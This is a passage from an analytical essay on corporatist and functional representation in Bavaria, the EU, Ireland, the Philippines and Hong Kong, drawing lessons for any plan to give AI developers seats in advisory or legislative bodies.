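Allocating seats by market value has another defect. A rule that helps a sector's firms raises their value, which would give them more seats at the next reallocation with which to defend the rule. Allocating seats by employment wouldn't reward firms for winning favours, but it would give almost none to AI developers, whose products may put other sectors' employees out of work. Guaranteeing every sector at least one seat would help AI developers, but it would also reward any industry that got itself listed as two sectors, for example by separating chip designers from cloud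 companies.

### How a list ages

After that much bargaining, few people want to reopen the numbers, and the Bavarian Senate shows how long they can last. Bavaria, then under American occupation, adopted a constitution in 1946 with an ordinary elected parliament, the Landtag, and a Senate to represent social, economic, cultural and municipal bodies. Some politicians in the CSU, the dominant conservative party, had wanted something closer to a chamber of estates. *Demokratische Erneuerung unter dem Sternenbanner* (1998), a history of the constitution's origins, describes how the powerful second chamber they planned became a powerless Senate.

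The Senate had 60 members from ten groups. Farming and the trade unions had 11 each. Industry and commerce had 5, as did the crafts, the cooperatives, the religious communities and the charities. Municipalities had 6, the professions 4, and universities and academies 3. Members served for six years, and a third of the terms ended every two years.

The Senate could comment on government bills, propose bills of its own, and object to a law within a month of the Landtag passing it. The Landtag then decided whether to take the objection into account. The Americans had also asked for Article 179, which barred the bodies represented in the Senate from exercising public authority or forcing anyone to join them. This was a sensible precaution, since the Nazis had turned sector bodies into instruments of the state only a dozen years earlier. It ruled out the compulsory membership in Schmitter's definition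 of corporatism.

In October 1997 the CSU proposed a reform of the Senate. The bill's sponsors, Glück, Welnhofer and Weiß, noted in *Gesetzentwurf zur Reform der Bayerischen Verfassung, den Senat betreffend* that the Senate's constitutional rules had not changed in its fifty years. Farming's share of working Bavarians had fallen from about three in ten after the war to about one in twenty, but farming still had more than twice as many seats as industry and commerce.

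The reform would have moved 13 seats. Farming and the unions would have lost four each, the cooperatives two, and industry, the crafts and the professions one each. The seats would have gone to eight new groups: disabled people, women's organisations, family associations, youth, aid organisations, environmentalists, cultural and heritage groups, and sport. Most of these represent causes or parts of the population, and no business sector that had grown up since 1946 would have gained a seat of its own. The electronics firms around Munich would have shared four seats with the rest of industry and commerce, down from five.

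The old wording had also helped the established groups by giving seats only to corporate bodies, so an interest that nobody had yet organised as one could not qualify, however large it was. Even the reformers planned to wait until 2000, partly because the new groups needed time to write rules for electing their representatives. A young industry is in a similar position. It has few associations, its firms are busy, and other groups have taken the seats by the time it has an organisation that could hold one.

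A list of sectors drawn up in 2020 would have had no separate place for AI developers. Anthropic did not exist, and OpenAI would probably have been classed under software or research and represented by a far larger company. A list drawn up now could include AI developers, but if it defined them as firms that train models with more than a set amount of computing power, it would leave out a firm that got the same results with less.

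Bavarian voters abolished the Senate before the reform could be tested. A citizens' initiative called "Lean State without a Senate" had collected enough signatures to force a referendum on abolition. The Senate advised the Landtag to reject the initiative and offer reform as an alternative, and the Landtag did. In the vote on 8 February 1998, 69.2% chose abolition, 23.6% chose reform, and 7.1% rejected both, according to the judgment of the Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, Bavaria's constitutional court. Turnout was 39.9%, so 27.3% of the electorate voted for abolition.

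The bodies concerned resisted abolition. An alliance that included the associations of Bavaria's towns, districts and municipalities printed posters and leaflets in favour of reform, and the interior ministry warned local officials not to hand them out in an official capacity. After losing the vote, the Senate asked the court to strike down the abolition law. It argued that a minority of the electorate was not enough to change the constitution, and that representing the people through groups was one of the constitution's basic democratic ideas. The court let the abolition stand, and the Senate closed at the end of 1999.

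### How often anyone followed the advice

Neither the reform bill nor the judgment contains a count of how often the Landtag changed a law because of the Senate. The bill's sponsors praised the Senate's important contributions to Bavaria's development, but they were trying to save it. The European Union's counterpart has much better records, but its influence on legislation is also unclear.

The 1957 Treaty of Rome established the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC). The committee has up to 350 members in three groups: employers, workers, and civil society organisations, which include farmers and consumers. National governments nominate members for renewable five-year terms. Having three broad groups avoids most of the weighting problem, because nobody has to decide how many seats banking should get relative to farming. The three groups have equal numbers in the teams that draft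 the committee's opinions. The EU's lawmakers must consult the EESC on many subjects but can ignore its advice.

The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's advisory bodies* (2026) examined the committee's work from 2019 to 2024, when it produced 1,015 opinions. Of the 336 opinions that EU law required lawmakers to request, 71% met the official deadline. The committee says it cares more about delivering an opinion before the responsible European Parliament committee votes, which it did in 84% of the cases the auditors could check. Requested opinions took an average of 97 days in 2019 and 120 in 2024, partly because the three groups try to reach a consensus first.

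Nobody knows how many of these opinions changed a law, because the committee does not systematically track it. It once published a report on its successes, covering 11 opinions. The auditors took ten opinions on legislative proposals and used AI tools to compare the original proposal, the committee's suggestions and the final law. In nine of the ten, they found possible overlaps between the suggestions and the final law.

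This overlap is weak evidence of influence, and the auditors themselves warned that it cannot show cause. Laws change a lot on their way through the Parliament and the Council, and a committee that comments on dozens of points will often find one of them in the final text. In the auditors' best example, the EESC opposed a definition in a 2022 proposal on protected names for food and drink, and the final law left it out. The EESC also opposed giving several tasks to the EU's trademark office, and the final law dropped most of them. Lawmakers may have listened to the committee, or they may have heard the same complaints from national ministries and food producers.

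Researchers have mostly treated influence as something such committees have to earn. In *Consultative committees in the European Union*, Panke, Hönnige and Gollub (2015) examine when bodies that can advise but not vote affect legislation, and find that they face several obstacles. One obstacle is the committees' own output. Hönnige, Alexandrova and Panke point out in *The Logic behind Institutionalised Expertise Provision in the EU* that the EESC does not always respond when lawmakers ask for its opinion. The EESC's president, Oliver Röpke, was more positive in an interview with the Greek newspaper To Vima and listed its "big wins", as any president of an advisory committee probably would.

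### Are weak seats harmless?

Because advice has so little effect, a seat that only gives advice can do little harm, at least to competition. None of the three bodies could control who entered a market. A member who disliked a new competitor could write an unfavourable opinion, which the government was free to ignore, and there is no sign in these records of established firms using their seats to keep newcomers out. An AI developer with this kind of seat could not stop a rival from releasing a model.

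The EESC employed 712 people in 2024 and had a budget of €165 million. It issues about 170 opinions a year on average, so the budget comes to nearly €1 million per opinion, though the money also pays for events and other work. Spending that much to hear from employers, unions and campaigners is hard to defend without knowing whether the opinions make any difference.

Members of advisory bodies also get early information. The Weimar council was to see major bills before the Reichstag did, and the EU can ask the EESC for its views before publishing a proposal. This mostly gives a union or a charity time to prepare its arguments, but it could be worth money to a company. A developer that knew six months ahead which safety tests a government was planning could start building them, while a competitor without a seat would have to wait until the plans were published. The old councils reduced this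 problem by seating associations, which could pass the news on to all their members, but giving a seat to a named firm does not.

The advice may also come from someone other than the member whose name is on it. The European Court of Auditors found that outside experts had contributed to 28 of the 30 EESC opinions it sampled. These experts received only expenses and allowances. The committee had no transparent criteria for choosing them, which the auditors saw as a risk of bias. On a technical subject like AI, unpaid experts are likely to come from organisations that can spare them.

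A chamber's weakness also protects its list of seat-holders from challenge. If the Bavarian Senate had been able to block laws, somebody would surely have asked before 1997 why farming had 11 seats and industry 5, but the allocation did so little damage that it was not worth contesting. A list drawn up when a chamber is weak can remain in force when the chamber gains power. The 1997 reform would have given the Senate the right to comment on every bill, including those from members of the Landtag, and to send a speaker to the Landtag's committees. It would also have repealed Article 179 as outdated. Farming would by then have had only seven seats, but that was still as many as the unions had and nearly twice as many as industry and commerce.

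The best protection against this is to provide a way to abolish the seats. Bavaria's parliament had voted to keep the Senate, and the associations with seats campaigned for it, so abolishing it took a citizens' initiative, which neither of them controlled. Most countries have no citizens' initiative that can amend the constitution. An expiry date in an AI council's founding law would serve the same purpose, because the seat-holders would have to persuade the legislature to renew their seats and could not just wait for it to lose interest in abolishing them.

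France's council of 1925 had a rule that could have made the German council's advice more useful. According to The New Republic, the prime minister had to publish the council's opinion on an economic bill and tell the council what the government had done about it, though he did not have to follow it. A duty to reply is a small burden on a government, and it lets members learn what became of their advice. The European Commission does something similar for the EESC, summarizing every quarter how it has responded to the committee's opinions. But the Parliament and the Council settle the final text of EU laws, so the Commission's replies are not enough to tell how much of the advice became law.

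## Choosing who speaks for a sector, as in Ireland's Senate

After a government divides seats among sectors, someone still has to choose who fills them. Ireland's 1937 constitution reserved 43 of the 60 Senate seats for people with experience of particular occupations and left parliament to decide who would elect them. Parliament gave the vote to its own members and local councillors, and party politicians now hold almost all of the 43 seats.

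### Five panels and two ways in

The Senate, or Seanad, is the weaker house of the Irish parliament. It can delay most bills for 90 days, after which the lower house, the Dáil, can pass them without it. The prime minister, or Taoiseach, appoints 11 senators and university graduates elect six. The rest come from five "panels", which are lists of candidates with "knowledge and practical experience" of a field. Éamon de Valera, whose government drafted the constitution, drew on Catholic social teaching for the panels. Pope Pius XI had argued in 1931 that occupational bodies should stand between the individual and the state, much as Durkheim had.

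A candidate can get onto a panel in two ways. Any four members of the Oireachtas can nominate one, or an association on an official register can. Each route has a guaranteed minimum number of seats on every panel. The 2025 figures are in the official results, Houses of the Oireachtas' *Seanad General Election, January 2025 and Bye-Elections to 2020-2025 Seanad* (2026):

| Panel | Seats | Minimum from each route | Registered associations | Seats won by associations' candidates |
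|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural and Educational | 5 | 2 | 35 | 3 |
| Agricultural | 11 | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Labour | 11 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Industrial and Commercial | 9 | 3 | 48 | 5 |
| Administrative (public administration and social services) | 7 | 3 | 23 | 3 |
| Total | 43 | 16 | 120 | 22 |

The register is open only to bodies that mainly represent a panel's field. The government guide *How the Seanad is Elected (Upper House of Parliament)* (gov.ie, 2020) adds that bodies run mainly for profit cannot join. The publicans' federation can therefore nominate candidates, but a brewery can't.

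An official and a judge check that each candidate has suitable experience. Ballot papers then go by post to members of the new Dáil, the outgoing Senate and every county and city council, but not to the associations. In January 2025 there were 1,171 voters, about four-fifths of them councillors.

### How party politicians came to fill them

Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, the two largest parties, each had roughly 300 of those 1,171 voters. On the Agricultural Panel, 96 votes were enough to guarantee a seat, so each party could expect about three of the 11 seats if its members voted for its candidates. Fianna Fáil won three and Fine Gael four. The ballot paper does not show a candidate's party, but this hardly matters because the voters are professional politicians and candidates drive around the country to canvass them.

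The experience test excludes very few people. The Labour Panel's current senators include a hotelier and an estate agent, both from Fianna Fáil, and the official list records each as having practical experience of labour.

Candidates who came from the sectors themselves did badly. These are some of the people whom associations nominated in 2025, with their first-preference votes out of about 1,150:

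| Candidate | Nominating bodies | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Flynn, lecturer | University teachers' federation | 0 | Lost |
| Adrian Cummins, head of the Restaurants Association | Eight trade bodies, including his own | 8 | Lost |
| Matt Dempsey, farmer and agricultural journalist | Royal Dublin Society | 9 | Lost |
| Joan Carthy, disability advocate | Nine charities and campaign groups | 21 | Lost |
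| Eileen Lynch, Fine Gael councillor and solicitor | Greyhound owners and breeders | 46 | Won |
| Ollie Crowe, Fianna Fáil senator | Publicans' federation | 69 | Won |
| Mark Daly, Fianna Fáil senator | Irish Kidney Association | 169 | Won |

All 22 winners from the associations' lists were serving or former politicians. An association that wants an ally in the Senate has good reason to back a sitting senator, who will probably win and remember the favour, over its own chief executive, who might get eight votes. Fianna Fáil's headquarters did not have to organise this. Its director of elections said that members seek nominations from the associations on their own and that the party had influence only over nominations from inside parliament, according to The Irish Times' *Sinn Féin and Fine Gael gain in Seanad election* (2025). So many members stood that they split the party's vote, and it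 lost three seats.

Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael still won 13 panel seats each, and Sinn Féin won six, according to The Irish Times' *Marathon five-day Seanad count ends with women taking 20 of 49 seats* (2025). Smaller parties took five, leaving independents with six of the 43 panel seats. The Taoiseach then gave all 11 of his appointments to Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, which were in government together.

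Surprisingly, the two established parties, Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael, did better through the nomination route meant for occupations. They won 19 of the 22 seats that went to candidates nominated by associations, but only seven of the 21 that went to candidates nominated in parliament. Four of the six independents got in through parliament, where any four like-minded members could nominate a candidate.

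The university seats are a useful comparison because their voters are graduates. Independents won all six in 2025, although Labour and the Greens both ran candidates. The comparison is imperfect, since the parties care less about these seats and several of the winners were well-known sitting senators. But it suggests that the parties win the panel seats more because politicians do the voting than because of anything about the Senate itself.

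A by-election in November 2026 had an even narrower electorate, because only the 233 members of the Oireachtas vote when a panel seat falls vacant. The seat was on the Cultural and Educational Panel, and its previous holder had left it for the Dáil. Fianna Fáil and Fine Gael together had 51.5% of the voters, according to a figure from the broadcaster RTÉ quoted in *Seanad by-election* (WorldbyStorm, 2026). Fianna Fáil did not run anyone and was expected to support Fine Gael's candidate, Ray McAdam, according to *Four candidates vying for seat in Seanad by-election* (Burne, 2026). McAdam won on the first count with 116 of 221 votes. The Genealogical Society of Ireland nominated him, but Fine Gael's main reason for wanting him in this functional seat was territorial, because it had nobody in parliament from his part of Dublin, where he had lost a Dáil by-election in May.

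Party control of these seats probably protects the public from narrow lobbies, because a Fianna Fáil senator has to think about voters in general, while the head of the Restaurants Association would have been in the Senate to speak for restaurants. But a country that prefers party politicians does not need panels, and the panels give the false impression that farmers and workers have chosen their representatives.

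### Attempts to give someone else the vote

Article 19 of the constitution allows parliament to pass a law letting vocational groups elect senators directly, in place of an equal number from the panels, but parliament has never passed such a law.

The best chance for vocational representation came early. In 1938 a senator proposed a commission on vocational organisation, and the government set one up in January 1939 under Michael Browne, the Catholic bishop of Galway. The 539-page report of the Commission on Vocational Organisation (1944), usually dated 1943, criticised the civil service and proposed a national assembly of vocational bodies. The government then asked its departments to assess the plan, which would have reduced their power.

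They were still examining it in March 1945, according to Houses of the Oireachtas' *Vocational Organisation* (1945), the record of a Dáil exchange. De Valera, the Taoiseach, said that vocational bodies ought to grow naturally, and noted that the bishop had said so in his foreword. A deputy asked whether he agreed with his industry minister, Seán Lemass, that the report was "a slovenly document", but the chair cut the question off.

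Two years later de Valera listed what the government had done about the report. The Houses of the Oireachtas' *Recommendations of Vocational Organisation Commission* (1947) records laws on hire purchase, industrial relations and auctioneers, and a new medical advisory council. None of these concerned the Senate. Vocational bodies had less reason to organise while they had no votes, which weakens the case for waiting until they grew before giving them votes.

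In 2013 Enda Kenny's government, led by Fine Gael, asked voters to abolish the Senate. Voters refused by 51.7% to 48.3%, on a turnout of 39%. Unlike Bavaria's 1998 ballot, the Irish one had no reform option, but many campaigners for keeping the Senate promised to reform it afterwards.

Reform has mostly failed. In 2015 a working group proposed that the public elect 30 of the 43 panel senators and politicians elect the other 13. In 2018 a cross-party group under Senator Michael McDowell drafted reforms that would not need another referendum. No government has enacted either plan.

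In 1979 voters agreed that graduates of other colleges could have a vote for the university seats, but successive governments did nothing until the Supreme Court ruled against the restriction in 2023. A 2024 law then created a single constituency for graduates of all the designated colleges, starting with the next Senate general election. The panels still have an electorate of under 1,200, according to the state election body's review of the last vote (Electoral Commission, 2025).

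A reform would take Senate votes away from the members of parliament who would have to pass it, and from the councillors who work for them at elections. It is also unclear how much better the seats would represent their sectors if the public elected them. Parties run candidates in almost every other public election and would run them in this one. A farmer would have one of more than three million votes for the Agricultural Panel.

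### Appointment and party lists in the Philippines

The Philippines has tried a wider electorate. Ferdinand Marcos created 14 seats for farm workers, industrial workers and young people in the 1978 legislature. He wanted each sector to have a single organisation that he approved, as in Schmitter's state corporatism, but Philippine society was too fluid for him to impose this arrangement.

After Marcos fell, the 1987 constitution let the president appoint members for sectors such as labour, peasants, the urban poor, women and youth until 1998. Presidents appointed 16 to the first Congress, 15 to the second and 25 to the third. Nobody had fixed each sector's share of the seats, and by the third Congress labour had nine and women two. In the first Congress, one woman represented both women and disabled people. When she died in 1989, her male replacement represented only disabled people. Also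 in 1989, the Supreme Court held that a commission of legislators had to confirm the appointees, so established politicians could reject a sector's representative.

The Philippine party-list system, which began in 1998, replaced appointment with election. A fifth of the seats in the House of Representatives go to party lists, and every voter chooses one list as well as a district member. A list with at least 2% of the vote is guaranteed a seat, and no list can have more than three. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the system was for marginalised and underrepresented groups, and that nominees had to belong to the groups they represented. Still, Juan Miguel Arroyo, the son of President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, entered the House in 2010 for a group representing security guards and tricycle drivers.

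The Court reversed its position in 2013 in *Atong Paglaum v. Commission on Elections*, a case brought by dozens of groups that the election commission had tried to keep off the ballot. It held that national and regional parties could run lists without representing any sector or marginalised group, and that major parties could take part through allied sectoral wings. A sectoral party's nominee did not have to belong to the sector if they had a record of advocating for it. The judges noted that the constitution's drafters had considered reserving these seats permanently for sectors and had voted the idea down. This is a plausible reading of the constitution, but it left little in the law to keep the seats for the people the public thought they were for.

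The election watchdog Kontra Daya has since judged that 120 of the 177 groups running in 2022, and 86 of the 156 in 2025, did not represent the marginalised, for reasons including ties to political families, big business or the security forces. Kontra Daya is a campaign group, and its count covers every group on the ballot, including those that won no seats. A congressman from a rich family may also still work hard for fishermen. Even so, these are large shares, and the Arroyo case shows that the problem is older than the 2013 ruling.

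The voting system is much of the reason. A list needed more than 800,000 votes in 2025 to be certain of a seat, and few organisations of fishermen or domestic workers can pay for a national campaign. A political family already has money and a famous name. The three-seat limit was meant to stop any one group from dominating, but it also gives a wealthy backer with more votes than three seats require a reason to start another list.

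### Politicians or associations

In both countries, most seat-holders came from outside the sector they represented. Irish politicians chose other politicians, and Philippine voters chose from lists that anyone with enough money could set up. If associations chose the seat-holders themselves, as Article 19 would allow, parties would lose their built-in advantage, and candidates would compete within the associations instead.

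Suppose a trade association has 100 member firms and the five largest pay 60% of its budget. If votes are proportional to fees, those five firms choose the representative. If every firm has one vote, the other 95 can outvote them, but the five can threaten to leave and take most of the budget. The association's staff will know this when they draw up the shortlist. Hong Kong gave many of the votes in its functional constituencies to companies and associations, and some of those electorates became very small.

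Firms and workers outside the association have no say. Under Ireland's constitution, the Labour Panel is for labour "whether organised or unorganised", but only two organisations can nominate candidates, the Irish Congress of Trade Unions and a smaller body for professional and service associations. Someone who belongs to neither needs the support of four members of parliament to be nominated.

An AI developers' seat would run into both problems. Under Ireland's rules OpenAI could not nominate anyone, because it is a business, but the Irish Computer Society could. In 2025 the society, the country's main employers' confederation and the motor industry's association all backed a sales manager, who got 14 votes out of 1,147. If politicians chose the holder, the AI seat would probably go to a party member with a slight interest in software. If the industry chose, the obvious association to do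 it would be the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 for companies that build the most advanced models. It would choose someone those companies could accept, and a start-up too small to join would have no vote. In a broader association with one vote per firm, the thousands of companies that build products on other firms' models would outnumber the few that train them. These companies are customers of the large developers, and sometimes competitors, so their representative might be good at holding the developers to account, but it would be odd to call that person the AI developers' representative.

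## Giving sectors votes on laws, as in Hong Kong

In Hong Kong, business and professional sectors have elected members of the Legislative Council since 1985, and those members vote on laws like the other members. For most of the period from 2004 to 2021, sector members held half the seats, and a special voting rule let them block most proposals that did not come from the government. By contrast, the German and Bavarian chambers could only advise, and party politicians took over Ireland's vocational panels.

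### From 12 seats to 30

Until 1985 the British governor appointed every legislator, many of them from business and the professions. After Britain agreed in 1984 to return Hong Kong to China, the colonial government began to replace appointments with elections. It started with functional constituencies, Hong Kong's name for sector seats. Their first voters mostly belonged to bodies the government already dealt with. Of the 12 seats, the General Chamber of Commerce elected one member, the Association of Banks one, and the trade unions two.

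The seats later suited the Chinese government in Beijing too. Loh (2006) writes in *Functional Constituencies* that Beijing feared direct elections would produce legislators hostile to China, and business leaders feared they would lead to welfare spending and higher taxes. Loh was not a neutral observer, since she had won a directly elected seat in 1995 and later founded a think tank that proposed reforms.

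| Election | Elected by the public in districts | Functional seats | Other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 0 | 12 | 12 elected by local councillors, the rest appointees and officials |
| 1991 | 18 | 21 | Appointees and officials |
| 1995 | 20 | 30 | 10 elected by local councillors |
| 1998 | 20 | 30 | 10 elected by an Election Committee |
| 2000 | 24 | 30 | 6 elected by the Election Committee |
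| 2004 | 30 | 30 | None |
| 2012 | 35 | 35 | None |
| 2021 and 2025 | 20 | 30 | 40 elected by the Election Committee |

Five of the 35 functional seats in 2012 were open to every voter who had no other functional vote. China's legislature abolished those five seats in its 2021 overhaul, which followed the mass protests of 2019, and gave 40 seats to the Election Committee, twice as many as the general public elects. The committee has 1,500 members, largely from business sectors, professions and political bodies, and also elects the chief executive, who heads Hong Kong's government. Only 5,640 people voted when its sectors chose new members on 22 November 2026, according to Global Times' *Hong Kong Election Committee Subsector Ordinary Elections successfully held* (2026). Xinhua's *Hong Kong announces results of 2026 Election Committee subsector elections* (2026) reports 856 candidates for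 723 contested places.

### Companies as voters

In Hong Kong, a company or an association can be a voter. It names a person to cast its vote and chooses its own way of deciding how to vote. Of the 28 functional constituencies in 2004, Loh counted nine with only corporate voters, nine with both corporate and individual voters, and ten with only individuals. Outsiders could not easily learn who controlled a corporate vote. Anyone could look at the register of voters, but copying it for a purpose unrelated to an election was a crime punishable by up to six months in prison.

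No company could vote in more than one functional constituency. But many Hong Kong corporate groups have dozens or even hundreds of subsidiaries, as the South China Morning Post pointed out, and each is legally a separate company.

David Webb, a campaigner for shareholders' rights, traced the owners of the 191 companies and associations entitled to elect the transport member. Webb-site's *Corporate Voting in HK Elections* (2005) shows that the Kwok family, who controlled the developer Sun Hung Kai Properties, had stakes in 11 of them. The developer, or a bus group in which it held a third of the shares, owned a majority of only six. Six votes can overturn a lead of up to five among the other voters, which could decide an election with 182 registered voters but would almost never decide one in a district with 100,000.

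The Hong Kong government controlled three of the voters in the transport sector, including the airport authority, so it had a say in electing the legislature that was supposed to check it. The governments of Dubai and Singapore jointly owned another voter through their port companies.

Associations could multiply too. Webb found 36 for taxis, 19 for minibuses and 10 for driving instructors. Together these made up a third of the transport electorate, and they probably shared many members. The number of registered transport voters rose from 137 in 1998 to 182 in 2004, and Webb doubted that the industry had grown to match. In *Corporate power* (2016), Fung and Lam reported that about one in ten corporate voters in the catering constituency had links to four conglomerates.

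Most firms had no vote. Hong Kong had 65,248 wholesale and retail establishments in 2012 but only 7,242 voters in their constituency, according to the South China Morning Post, because a firm could vote only if it belonged to an association that the government had chosen to recognise. An AI constituency under the same rules could give Alphabet three votes, through its companies Google, Waymo and Isomorphic Labs, and give a start-up none.

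### Mass electorates in 1995

When Chris Patten became the last British governor in 1992, Britain and China had already agreed on the number of directly elected seats for 1995. They had also agreed on nine new functional seats, but not on who would vote for them. Patten gave the vote to nearly everyone who worked in the sectors concerned. The seat for finance, insurance, property and business services had 171,534 registered voters, and a cleaner at a bank could have the same vote as a director.

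Andrew Cheng of the Democratic Party won that seat with 25,658 votes, 40% of the total, against five opponents. The Democrats won one more of the nine new seats, and labour activists from the pro-democracy side won two. The pro-business Liberal Party won three. The last two went to the DAB, the main pro-Beijing party, and to a former senior civil servant. Pro-business candidates could still win in the mass electorates, but they had to compete for employees' votes.

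Beijing had promised that the legislators elected in 1995 could stay on after the handover of 1 July 1997, but it regarded Patten's reforms as a breach of its agreements with Britain and replaced the council with an appointed one. When elections resumed in 1998, the number of registered functional voters fell from over 1.1 million to under 140,000. Fewer than 200 insurers elected Bernard Chan, whose family owned an insurance company, to the insurance seat in place of Cheng. He kept the seat for ten years.

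Narrowing the electorate did not always change the winner. Miriam Lau of the Liberal Party won the transport and communication seat in 1995 against four opponents, and then held the transport seat until 2012. But from 1998 she answered to 137 voters instead of 109,716.

The clearest difference is in how often anyone bothered to compete:

| Election | Functional seats | Won without a contest |
|---|---|---|
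| 1985 | 12 | 5 |
| 1995, the nine new seats | 9 | 0 |
| 1995, the older seats | 21 | 9 |
| 2004 | 30 | 11 |
| 2008 | 30 | 14 |
| 2021 | 30 | 0 |

Patten had also replaced company votes with individual votes in the older seats, but many of their electorates stayed small and nine still had only one candidate. Banning corporate voting is therefore probably not enough to ensure contested elections, because a challenger has little reason to stand if they can list every voter in advance and see that most will back the sitting member. From 2021 a government committee vetted every candidate, so the 2021 figure does not mean that the seats had become more open.

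This is the closest thing to an experiment in the history of functional seats, but other things changed too. Insurance is a much narrower field than finance, property and business services together, and the voters who lost their say in 1997 also came under a new sovereign that year.

### The technology seat

Hong Kong gave information technology a seat in 1998. In 2015 the seat had 5,650 voters, most of them individual members of professional societies. Young (2016) calculated that they were only 7% of the 82,973 people who worked or owned a business in the sector. Still, they were numerous and independent enough to elect members the government did not want. Sin Chung-kai of the Democratic Party won the seat in 1998, and Charles Mok, a pro-democracy internet entrepreneur, held it from 2012 to 2020.

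In 2021 the seat became Technology and Innovation, and 73 organisations replaced its individual voters. Programmers and engineers could no longer vote in it unless one of these organisations chose them to cast its vote. Duncan Chiu, a pro-Beijing venture capitalist, won that year's election.

Corporate voters did not have to be local either, though individual voters had to be permanent residents of Hong Kong. In the matching technology section of the Election Committee, the South China Morning Post found a firm whose only two directors came from mainland China, one of them a senior member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

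Some people gained votes in the overhaul. At least 41 voters could cast four votes each in 2021, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *41 privileged voters have 7200 times greater power* (2021). Each could vote in a district, in a profession, on behalf of a company and on the Election Committee.

This is the closest precedent for an AI seat, and it shows how much depends on who can vote. The sector kept its seat on the council under a new name, but its workforce lost control of the seat.

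### How 15 members could defeat 45

From 1998 to 2021, a government bill needed a simple majority of the members present. Under a rule called split voting, a bill, motion or amendment from an individual member needed separate majorities among the functional members and the geographical members, whom the public elected in districts.

Suppose all 60 members of the 2004 council attended, 30 geographical and 30 functional. If all the geographical members and 15 functional members voted for a motion, it would have 45 votes to 15. It would still fail, because it also needed a majority of the functional members, which is 16. Webb-site correctly gives the blocking number as 15, while Loh gives 16. Fifteen geographical members could likewise defeat the other 45.

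Eleven functional members won their seats unopposed in 2004. They needed the votes of only four other functional members to block anything an individual member proposed.

Abstaining had the same effect as voting against, because the rule required a majority of those present. South China Morning Post's *Split voting is crippling Legco, critics warn* describes two votes from the 2008–09 session. In one, members backed an amendment on policy for the elderly by 25 to 6, but it failed because only 10 of the 24 functional members present voted for it, while 6 voted against and 8 abstained. In the other, the member for the medical sector proposed that the government buy back shares in the Link Reit, a trust that had taken over the shopping centres in public housing estates. The council voted 27 to 17 in favour, but the proposal failed because 13 of the 22 functional members present opposed it.

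The newspaper also found that more than a third of motions from pro-democracy members failed, compared with one in six from other members. This is weak evidence against split voting, since the opposition was a minority and would have lost many votes under any rule. The better measure is the number of motions that would have passed without split voting. Catholic Monitors, a church group, counted a record 98 of these in a single session, according to South China Morning Post's *'Split voting' and abstentions kill record number of Legco proposals*.

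Most of these motions would not have bound the government anyway. Members could not introduce bills about public spending, political structure or the operation of government, and they needed the chief executive's written consent to introduce bills related to government policy. Split voting mattered more for amendments to government bills, which would have become law if passed, and for motions to investigate the government.

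Mok proposed one such investigation in 2013. The government had granted free television licences to companies linked to two established pay-television groups but refused one to a new company, and he wanted the council to use its legal powers to find out why. The geographical members supported him, but other functional members voted the motion down. The new company may not have deserved a licence, but the vote meant that officials did not have to explain the refusal to the council.

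Since 2021, the 40 Election Committee members have formed one of the two groups, and the functional and geographical members together the other. If everyone attends, 20 Election Committee members can defeat a motion that the other 70 members support.

### Labour, competition and consumers

In June 1997, the council with mass electorates passed a collective bargaining bill from Lee Cheuk-yan, a union leader who had won the manufacturing seat in 1995 with 30,510 votes. The law gave unions with enough support the right to negotiate with employers. The appointed council that took over in July suspended it within weeks and repealed it that autumn, and no later council has passed a similar law.

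Unions got a minimum wage only once the government agreed with them. Ministers introduced a bill, which needed just one majority, and the council passed it in 2010. During the debate over the rate, Tommy Cheung, who held the catering seat, suggested HK$20 an hour. The first rate was HK$28.

Competition law took even longer. In 2006, Loh called Hong Kong the only developed economy without a general competition law, and wrote that functional members had opposed one. The government was also partly responsible for the delay, because it had preferred to deal with one industry at a time and did not promise a review until 2005. The council passed a law in 2012, after ministers dropped a provision that would have let injured firms start their own cases. Opponents of the measure included many small businesses as well as large conglomerates.

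It is harder to show that functional seats raised prices for consumers. Webb complained that the transport member kept asking for lower diesel duty, although it was already far below petrol duty, and that taxi and minibus owners had received HK$1.4 billion in public grants to switch to cleaner fuel. But governments also subsidise taxi owners in places without a transport seat, and the grants paid for cleaner air as well.

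Two studies in Loh's book examined the members' work more systematically. Rowena Kwok and Chow Chiu Tak studied questions, motions, attendance and votes on social policy from 1998 to 2004, and found that functional members worked hardest when their own sector's interests were at stake. On other subjects, members who belonged to a party followed it, and functional members in general tended to support the government. Tony Latter, a former deputy head of Hong Kong's monetary authority, studied economic policy from 2000 to 2004 and similarly found that members put their sector first and their party second. Only about a third took independent positions to any significant degree.

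Some members were proud of this. Before the 2004 election the engineering member, Raymond Ho, told his voters that his efforts had led the government to commit HK$29 billion a year to infrastructure, about 10% more than before. He may have exaggerated his influence, but it was a sensible claim to make to engineers.

Others did very little. Four of the six legislators who missed the most votes in one session were functional members who had won unopposed in 2008, according to South China Morning Post's *Easy come*. One was David Li, a banker who held the finance seat from 1985, when he also had no opponent, until 2012. Directly elected members missed votes too, including a radical opposition party that missed 39% of them that session.

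### What a connection was worth to a firm

If seats helped their holders' businesses, the benefit should show up in the companies' accounts. Wong (2010), in *Political Connections and Firm Performance*, tested this for the Election Committee, which then did little except elect the chief executive. Its first 400 members, chosen in 1996, included many business people. Wong compared listed firms whose directors or large shareholders sat on the committee with firms that had no such connection, over the four years before the committee began and the four years after.

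The connected firms improved relative to the others on two of three measures: return on equity, which is profit compared with the money shareholders have put in, and the ratio of a firm's market value to its value in the accounts. Comparing changes instead of levels removes any fixed advantage the connected firms already had. But the Asian financial crisis struck in 1997, just as the second period began, and it may have affected the two groups differently for reasons unrelated to politics. Wong described the evidence as "not overwhelming".

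The study also does not measure the value of a seat in the legislature. Wong reasoned that if a nearly powerless position was worth something, a deeper connection would be worth more. That is plausible, but investors may have valued Beijing's approval of the committee members more than the position itself. Economic power did little to predict which firms got a place on the first committee, while firms with fewer employees were more likely to get one. Wong concluded that Beijing had picked the people it wanted to win over, and that powerful firms had not simply captured the state.

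### The defenders' case

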